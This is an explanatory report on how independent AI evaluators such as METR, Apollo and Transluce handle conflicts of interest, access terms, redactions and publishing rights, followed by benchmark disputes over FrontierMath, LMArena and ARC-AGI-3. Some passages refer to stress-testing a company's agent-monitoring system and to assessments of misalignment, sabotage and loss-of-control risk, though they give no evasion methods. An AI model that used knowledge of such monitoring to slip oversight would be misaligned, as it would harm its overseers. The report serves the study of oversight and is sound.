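Another objection does not depend on Bass's claims about payments. In November the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, published an open letter asking AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that most of the forum's twelve members belong to one network. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between all of them.

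Bak-Coleman gives several examples. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation called Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then directed the AI programme at Longview, one of METR's funders. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an evaluator of BP and Shell with connections like these.

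The comparison works for appearances, but it leaves out that many donors to AI safety give because they are afraid of the technology. A donor who owns Anthropic shares may profit from a reassuring report and still hope for an alarming one, so it is hard to predict which way any bias would run. Bak-Coleman would say this misses the point. He expects defenders to tell him that donors have given their shares away and former employees have sold theirs, and he replies that the public has to be able to trust the structure, whatever the individuals intend.

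His argument also affects how much readers can learn by comparing evaluators. In October 2026 an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who was at Redwood when the British paper on scheming criticised his work, is now on METR's technical staff. Both organisations may be excellent, but people who think METR shares its donors' assumptions will get little reassurance from a second opinion by close colleagues at Redwood.

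### Too weak to oversee anyone

The writer SE Gyges objects that METR is too close to the companies, too small to oversee them, and has no authority over them. Better donors would not solve the last two problems. METR has been fairly modest about its role. In the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have the formal arrangements it thought outside evaluators needed. It has since gained much more access, though on terms the companies had to agree to.

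Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes a harsher argument from inside the safety community. He thinks evaluations can prevent harm only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous models, and he says no such law exists. He argues that evaluators who test models anyway leave the public to prove each one is dangerous, when companies should have to prove their work is safe. The companies also decide who gets access to their models, and Alfour says insiders have told him they would lose access if they criticised a company in public. He has not named them, so outsiders can't verify this.

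Other members of the community replied that the EU, California and New York have passed AI laws, that evaluators helped bring such laws about, and that legislators find it easier to require a test that somebody already knows how to run. Others called it guilt by association to cite the house that Christiano and Amodei had shared about nine years earlier. Alfour answered that people who choose to live together are more likely to think alike, even if this proves nothing in a particular case, and that outsiders need such clues because people don't always reveal their motives. Alfour has an interest here too, since he suggests that donors who now support evaluations consider ControlAI instead.

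### METR's answer and its record

METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority and that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. According to Protos, METR's conflict policy states that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Some evaluators disagree with this policy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. Avoiding company fees makes METR depend more on the donors its critics dislike.

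METR's best answer may be a report it published on 5 November 2026. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions and that he agreed with many of them, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

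This is evidence against the idea that METR protects Anthropic, but it is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may be pleased to hear that a company is speeding up. The criticism of the risk report is harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic also redacted a lot of material, which kept METR from giving more detailed estimates and, as McCandlish admitted, made its work harder for others to check.

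### How close each tie is

A tie is direct if METR, or someone working on the assessment, receives something of value from the company or owns part of it. It is indirect if it comes through another organisation or a former job, and social if it consists of friendship, family or shared beliefs.

Medical research has similar rules. Emmes' *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) in Research Policy*, which uses a US federal definition, requires investigators to disclose certain financial interests that they, their spouses or their dependent children hold. Such a rule would cover a husband's shares but not a former housemate's.

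| Alleged tie | Grade | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free tokens from AI companies | Direct | METR confirms it |
| Staff who used to work at AI companies | Indirect, but direct for anyone who kept shares | The jobs are public knowledge; any remaining shares are not |
| Grants from Tallinn's fund | Indirect | METR names the fund; the $752,000 is a reported maximum |
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Indirect at most | Unverified, and Berger disputes part of it |
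| A board member's past role at Transluce | Indirect, and to another evaluator | Bak-Coleman reports it |
| Christiano's shared house with Amodei | Merely social | Press reports; METR left Christiano's centre in 2023 |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei | Merely social for METR | Press reports; it would matter more if Coefficient funds METR |
| Staff links to effective altruism | Merely social | Press reports, mostly about staff members' pasts |

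The free tokens have attracted less attention than the shared house, but they are the only tie in the table that is both direct and confirmed. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for evaluations are more like access than a donation. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to buy those. It could publish their value, or pay for them with some of its $71 million.

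The staff's former jobs don't all suggest a bias towards Anthropic either. Barnes worked for two of its competitors. A former employee may be loyal to a past employer, resent it, or know its weaknesses, and a work history doesn't show which.

### Attacked from opposite sides

Conservative critics think that METR exaggerates the danger, and Alfour thinks that it is too lenient with the companies. Criticism from both sides doesn't make METR neutral, because the complaints are about different things and both could be correct. METR might choose its topics because its donors fear a catastrophe, and then word its findings gently because it needs access to the next model. The public would then get too many reports about one kind of danger, all of them too favorable to the companies.

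The two faults would also need different remedies. Donors with other concerns might widen the evaluator's choice of topics, while a legal right of access would make it safer for the evaluator to offend a company. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against the second fault but has no bearing on the first.

### A procedure for handling conflicts

An evaluator could deal with its ties in the following order.

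1. **List them.** Everyone involved in an assessment, including board members and outside advisers, reports past employers, shares, job offers and close family connections. Mayo Clinic has members of its research ethics board complete a disclosure form when they are appointed and every year afterwards.
2. **Judge them.** METR's policy, in a passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. They then ask whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it.
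3. **Recuse people where necessary.** Recusal means stepping aside from a particular decision. Mayo Clinic keeps a recusal list and uses it when assigning reviewers. At another ethics board, the minutes record each declared conflict, the decision about it and any recusal, according to the University of Manitoba's *Conflicts of interest REB members and office of human research ethics personnel* (2025).
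4. **Disclose what remains.** The published assessment describes any conflict that the evaluator could not remove, as METR promises to do.
5. **Set cooling-off periods.** People wait for a fixed time when they move between AI companies and evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this in both directions, because an assessor may favour a former employer or a future one.
6. **Check the organisation.** The same paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation.

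Suppose an assessor left OpenAI 14 months ago, has sold her shares, and has a brother who still works there. A rule limited to her spouse and children wouldn't cover her brother, but METR's test probably would, since many readers would trust her work on OpenAI less if they knew about him. She could step aside from assessments of OpenAI and work on other companies' models. Her brother would still work at OpenAI when a two-year cooling-off period ended in 10 months.

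The weak point of METR's test is that its own staff have to imagine the reasonable person. They know and like their colleagues, and may find it hard to believe that a stranger would doubt them. Bak-Coleman applies the same test and clearly expects the opposite answer. Before each major assessment, METR could instead show its list of ties to outsiders, including a few open-weight developers, safety campaigners and opponents of regulation, and ask whether any tie would make them disregard the report. METR would then learn before publishing if most of one group said yes.

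The quoted passage is also about staff, while much of the criticism is about donors. Recusal can't solve that problem, because everyone at METR depends on its funding. The evaluator would have to refuse the donation, publish the amount, or share the assessment with an organisation that has different donors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests consortia of auditors to combine expertise, and these might also help with donor conflicts if the members don't all come from the same network.

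Cooling-off periods are easier to apply to new hires than to departing staff. An evaluator can decline to hire somebody who left OpenAI last month, but California, where METR is based, voids most contracts that stop an employee from joining another company. Legislators or the AI companies might have to restrict moves from evaluators to AI companies.

Some of the people who would have to follow these rules helped to write them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce among its authors, though being listed didn't commit them to every recommendation. Cooling-off periods would limit their own careers, which counts in their favour.

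### The cost of strict rules

The people best able to find faults in a company's safeguards have often built similar ones, and most of them have worked for an AI company or taken money from an AI safety donor. A hypothetical evaluator has 30 technical staff, of whom five left OpenAI, four left Anthropic and three left Google DeepMind in the past two years. If the evaluator bars these 12 only from assessing their former employer's models, 25 staff can work on an OpenAI model. If it also bars them from assessing competitors' models, 18 can. If it excludes everyone whose salary has come from a donor linked to effective altruism, it may have nobody left to do the assessment.

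The third rule would satisfy The Blaze and perhaps Bak-Coleman, but the evaluator would have to start again with much less experienced people. Companies could mislead them more easily, which Alfour would not want. Financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, partly because few other people understand it. Alfour accepts that a couple of senior staff from industry can be good, but objects to the combination of shared staff, friendships and dependence on the companies.

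It therefore seems sensible for the rule to depend on the kind of tie. Someone who owns shares in a company should not help assess it. Someone who left the company recently could help design the tests and explain how its systems work, while others score the results and write the conclusions. Disclosing an old friendship is probably enough, unless the friend is in charge of the model being tested. An evaluator could also ask one or two capable critics from outside the network to read the evidence and publish any disagreement. That would cost far less than replacing the staff, but the company would have to give the critics access to the evidence.

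## Agreeing access and the right to publish

Evaluators and their outside critics can see the evidence behind an evaluation only if the AI company agrees. An evaluator that refuses the company's money and hires nobody from the industry can still publish something misleading, because the company controls the model, the records and often part of the published text.

Suppose Alder, the invented evaluator with no ties to AI companies, wants to know how readily a closed lab's model helps with cyberattacks. The lab lets Alder test the public version, which has filters, but not the unfiltered version that its own engineers use. The lab then reads Alder's draft and removes two figures that it says are trade secrets. Everything Alder publishes may be true, but an open-weight developer who reads the report can't tell whether the missing figures were harmless and has little reason to take the lab's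 word.

Companies have had this kind of control over real evaluations. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought (the unedited text a model writes while it works through a problem). This access was fairly generous, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR disclosed this requirement in the post.

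### What the parties have to settle

An evaluator and a company need to agree on several things before the work starts:

- Which models and documents the evaluator sees. A test of a released model may reveal little about a stronger one that the company uses only internally.
- Which employees it may talk to, and whether the company learns who talked.
- How long the work lasts. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack got their six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones, and the first lasted only two days.
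- Who chooses the evaluator's team. A company has good reason to screen for security risks, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic.
- Who may remove passages from the report, on what grounds, and whether the evaluator may object in public.
- Who may end the work early.
- Whether the public hears about an assessment that ended early.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each developer therefore has to negotiate these terms with each evaluator. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

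### Three sets of terms

METR negotiated with four companies at once for its pilot in February and March 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR calls the companies' lack of a veto over the public report a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but admits that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Clubic and Reuters reported further details. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, which covers four assessors on different terms. Transluce set out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Zvi quotes Apollo's.

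| Term | METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and documents | Each company's most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about their abilities, use and monitoring | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models and records, different for each assessor |
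| Employees | Companies answered a questionnaire | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to pre-approved staff and ask for others |
| Length | One month | Not stated | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Choice of team | Not stated | Anthropic chose METR, which has six people there | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve each member of Transluce's team |
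| Redactions | Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | OpenAI may request removal of confidential material; Transluce and Apollo may explain how this affected their conclusions |
| Approval of the report | None, but companies saw a draft a week ahead | None | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results on internal-only models |
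| Ending early | A company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information | Not stated | Not stated; Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Defining narrow categories of confidential information in advance makes it harder for a company to call an embarrassing passage confidential after reading it. But these terms are known mostly from Anthropic's own account, and the arrangement is new. METR's critical report of 5 November isn't evidence of how well they work, because it came from a separate project that began earlier.

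The terms also don't apply to every evaluator Anthropic lets in. According to Reuters, the company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic starts evaluators on narrower terms because it wants them to show first that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. That is sensible for a new partner, but it means Anthropic can currently stop SecureBio from publishing findings about one of the most serious dangers.

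OpenAI's four assessments differ more than the joint announcement suggests. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents, but OpenAI limited the first phase to its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience". Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a large part of what Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do.

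Transluce rejects the label that Sam Altman used in September. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and treats the pilot as a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The right to publish refusals seems useful for any evaluator with little bargaining power, since it makes each refusal slightly embarrassing for the developer.

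### Assessments that disappear

METR's pilot allowed a company to withdraw for any reason without the public finding out. The four named companies stayed in, but outsiders can't tell whether any others started and left, because the report would not mention them.

A simple calculation shows how much this kind of option could distort the public record. Suppose that three in ten assessments turn out badly for the company, and that companies silently withdraw from half of the bad ones. Out of 20 assessments, 14 are good and six are bad. Three of the bad ones disappear, which leaves 17 published reports, three of them bad:

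3 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.18

Published results can understate how often assessments are bad if companies can withdraw before publication, even when every published report is honest. If 30 per cent of assessments are bad and companies withdraw from half of those, about 18 per cent of published results are bad. If they withdraw from four-fifths, the figure falls to about 8 per cent. In general, if a share *b* of assessments are bad and companies withdraw from a share *w* of those, the bad share of published results is *b*(1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *bw*).

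Silent exit would also treat developer communities differently. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. An evaluator can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, so the developer has no agreement to withdraw from. If open and closed models did equally badly in the example, the published record would show 30 per cent bad results for open models and 18 per cent for closed ones. Open-weight developers would be right to call that record unfair, even if they found no fault in any single test.

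METR offered the option because it depends on good relations with the companies and the pilot had no precedent. A company nervous about the outcome might have refused to start without a way out, and the public would then have learned nothing from it. METR's list of pilot terms is unusually candid. In it, METR reports that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. A tougher contract would not entirely prevent this restraint, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has reason to avoid offending the companies.

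An evaluator could fairly easily make silent exits visible by publishing the company's name, the subject of the assessment and the month the report is due before it starts work. In the example, readers would know that 20 assessments had begun and that three had produced no report. They could then work out that between 15 and 30 per cent had gone badly, depending on the results of the missing three. Transluce has more or less done this by announcing its OpenAI pilot in November, a few weeks before the work was due to start, so people will ask why if no report appears.

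### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks employees point out what evaluators have missed. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, quotes her complaint that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

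Apollo has some of the most detailed rules. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring confirmation is reasonable, because an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story. The rule about approaches is harder to defend, since the employees with the most worrying information may least want OpenAI to know they are talking.

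OpenAI had recently given them a reason to be careful. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, has said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and he says nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, all three researchers objected that its terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted, and accused the company of retreating from Altman's promise.

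These accounts don't contradict each other. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the access. They may resent the company that dismissed them, but anyone can check their criticism of the terms against what Apollo and Transluce have published, and much of it holds up. Whether OpenAI treated the three fairly depends on what they shared and what their instructions were.

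In either case, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. An engineer who has heard that three colleagues lost their jobs over an outside collaboration will probably hesitate to mention a problem to Apollo, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss them. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating in writing which information employees may give to assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. In October, METR asked AI developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would also make staff less afraid to speak.

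OpenAI has told its critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides could be right, since an assessor may see training records that no outsider has seen before and still be unable to ask employees working nearby about them.

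### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Some critics want evaluators to see everything that an employee can see. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that experiments on unreleased models would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI, however, can refuse Apollo's requests because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. These are legitimate reasons, but together they could justify refusing almost any request.

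A company has the strongest case for withholding information when an evaluator can do its job without it. Customers didn't agree to let METR read their conversations, and an evaluator rarely needs customers' names to assess whether a model would sabotage its developer. If an evaluator needs to know how often real users get help with a weapon, the company could run the evaluator's search on its records and return only the counts, although the evaluator would have to trust the company to run the search correctly. Lawyers' advice to a company is protected nearly everywhere, and a company that expected evaluators to read it might stop asking for advice about its safety problems.

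Access to model architecture is harder to agree on. Anthropic withholds these details because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when a risk assessment needs them. It also keeps the embedded METR team apart from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people at METR able to check the team's work. The underlying problem, according to Reuters' sources, is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous its model is.

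For the November report on Anthropic's pace of development, METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the report was redacted, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that details of what was driving the speed-up were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

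The first reason mainly serves Anthropic, but the second is a good one that even a campaigner who distrusts Anthropic might accept. Readers of the report can't tell which reason applied to each missing passage, so it would help to label each redaction, for example as "security" or "commercial". Anthropic's October terms already limit redactions to categories fixed in advance, so labelling them should take little extra work.

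Greater access can leave the public with less to check. A sceptic can rerun the public tests behind a METR conclusion, but has to trust METR when the conclusion relies on Anthropic's internal records, and METR's donors and staff ties are already in dispute. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This protects against a manager burying the report, but a competitor is unlikely to accept OpenAI's own foundation as a check on the company.

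Evaluators can publish some important findings without revealing a company's secrets. METR used non-public material from Anthropic to examine the company's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A company may have good reason to hide how its training works, but it is much harder to see why it would need to hide an evaluator's opinion that its argument is weak.

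The timing of publication can also affect security. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). If an evaluator finds a way to disable a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help attackers. The delay needs a fixed limit, though, because a company could otherwise keep working on the fix until after the model's launch. An evaluator's doubts about a company's reasoning don't help attackers, so they need no such delay.

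### Who can evaluate independently

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, helps clarify what the Forum's November letter means by "meaningfully independent". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

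Transluce has promised to document its OpenAI pilot against AEF-1. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and let Transluce use some of its own tools, which should help with the first two conditions. Whether six weeks is long enough depends on what Transluce finds. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with control over the presentation of results, and the public may know least about those models. The Forum's members have an interest in a standard they can meet, but the conditions are specific enough for outsiders to judge each report against them.

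Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator could get such conditions in the first place and keep them. Their framework distinguishes the power to decide what to test and how from control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They applied it to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model itself. The Kenyans got credit as co-authors, but it isn't clear that they could have repeated the test.

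In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling these resources never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows largely from the framework's definition, under which an evaluator is fully independent only if it can choose, run, publish and continue its work without anyone else's approval. An evaluator that relies on others for model access will almost never meet that definition. The definition is still useful for judging better-funded evaluators. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but it works on Anthropic's hardware and in its offices, under an arrangement that Anthropic entered voluntarily. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could still test the public versions of Claude but would lose access to the internal records behind its most important findings.

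Any evaluator with enough computing power can test DeepSeek's open-weight models and publish the results without DeepSeek's permission, but it can study an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model only if the company gives it access.

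## Choosing tests and scoring rules that competitors accept

Even an evaluator with full access must decide which tasks to set, what software to run each model in, and what counts as a pass. These choices can move a model from second place to first. Competitors are more likely to accept a result if the benchmark maker settled the rules before anyone knew whom they would favour. Several of the best-known AI benchmarks have instead had to explain or change their rules after someone claimed a win.

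### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, so that no model could have trained on them. The best models solved about 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the public learned that OpenAI had helped create the test when Epoch updated its paper that same day to thank the company for its support.

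Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them.

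A contractor complained publicly in January 2025. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it had an advantage over its competitors, because only OpenAI could try successive versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever did best.

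Epoch's main remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch was still preparing this set when the dispute began. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on those problems. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work.

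The held-out problems have since let outsiders check whether OpenAI's access to the others raised its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and had not seen the other 20. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the shared problems and 55 per cent of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out.

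These results are reassuring, but the held-out set is too small to detect any but a large advantage. With 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a gap of less than 15 points could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark also contained errors that affected every developer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This was lucky for Epoch, because a correction that put OpenAI first would have revived the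 argument over the benchmark's funding.

FrontierMath has a better reputation for disclosure than in January 2025, because Epoch now states OpenAI's funding and access beside the results. However, it is less useful for ranking the best models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. The announcement also quotes Epoch's Greg Burnham on the end of one era and the beginning of another. A competitor might dislike seeing the benchmark's maker quoted in its sponsor's advertisement, even if the score is sound.

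Epoch has also moved on to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose them, an editorial board judges whether they matter, and a computer must be able to verify any solution. No sponsor can hold the answers to an unsolved problem, which avoids the most serious problem in the original dispute, but a sponsor could still see the questions early.

### Publishing the best of 27

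LMArena, long known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes in head-to-head contests, so it has no answer key that could leak. It turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model that is 22 points ahead should win about 53 per cent of the time. Critics say that LMArena let some companies enter many times and publish only their best result.

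In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. They saw no private tests from academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish their weaker scores, and the version on the leaderboard could differ from the one available to customers.

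Publishing only the best score inflates it even if the variants are identical. Each measured score is the model's true score plus an error from the limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score will on average be too high by 0.56 standard errors with two equally good variants, 1.54 with 10, 2.0 with 27 and 2.25 with 50.

A company that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best can expect a score about two standard errors too high. A test by Singh and colleagues, who secretly submitted the same model twice, gives a realistic standard error. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Those margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high.

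LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. LMArena's better argument concerns the size of the effect. It puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what the formula gives for a standard error of 5, and says the inflation disappears as new users vote.

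How fast the inflation disappears depends on whether the old votes still count. If a company picks its best variant on 2,000 votes and the leaderboard then adds 2,000 new ones, the old votes still make up half the total, so half the inflation remains. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Dropping the votes used for selection would remove the bias at once, but the published score would be noisier at first.

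The 27 variants were probably not equally good. LMArena argues that testing helps companies find their best model, which also benefits users, and some of the gain from choosing among them is surely real. But the company finds the variant that Arena voters like best, and they may like it for its tone or confidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the 2025 findings and concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions.

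The two sides also disagree about whether the Arena treated open developers fairly:

| Complaint by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured companies could test privately under an unstated policy | The policy has been public since March 2024, and anyone may submit variants if there is capacity | Both may be true if small developers didn't know what they could ask for |
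| Open-weight models received about 30 per cent of the data and fully open-source models about 9 per cent | Open models make up 40.9 per cent | The first two figures add up to about 39, so the totals nearly agree |
| Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, and Reka's in at most 3.3 | The Arena shows the best models more often to please users | LMArena defends the difference and doesn't deny it |
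| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112 per cent | The experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge | LMArena is right that this isn't the live leaderboard |

Singh and colleagues also made mistakes. They report in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best simulated score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena points out that the simulation's result depends on how much they assumed the variants would differ. Several of them work for Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models, and they disclose this. As an entrant, Cohere had a reason to look for unfairness and was well placed to notice it.

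### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, the third series of ARC Prize's puzzles, is about the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A model plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize originally ran every model in the same simple harness, so that no developer would benefit from special software.

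OpenAI argued in July 2026 that this harness was unfair to its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest parts of the game once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

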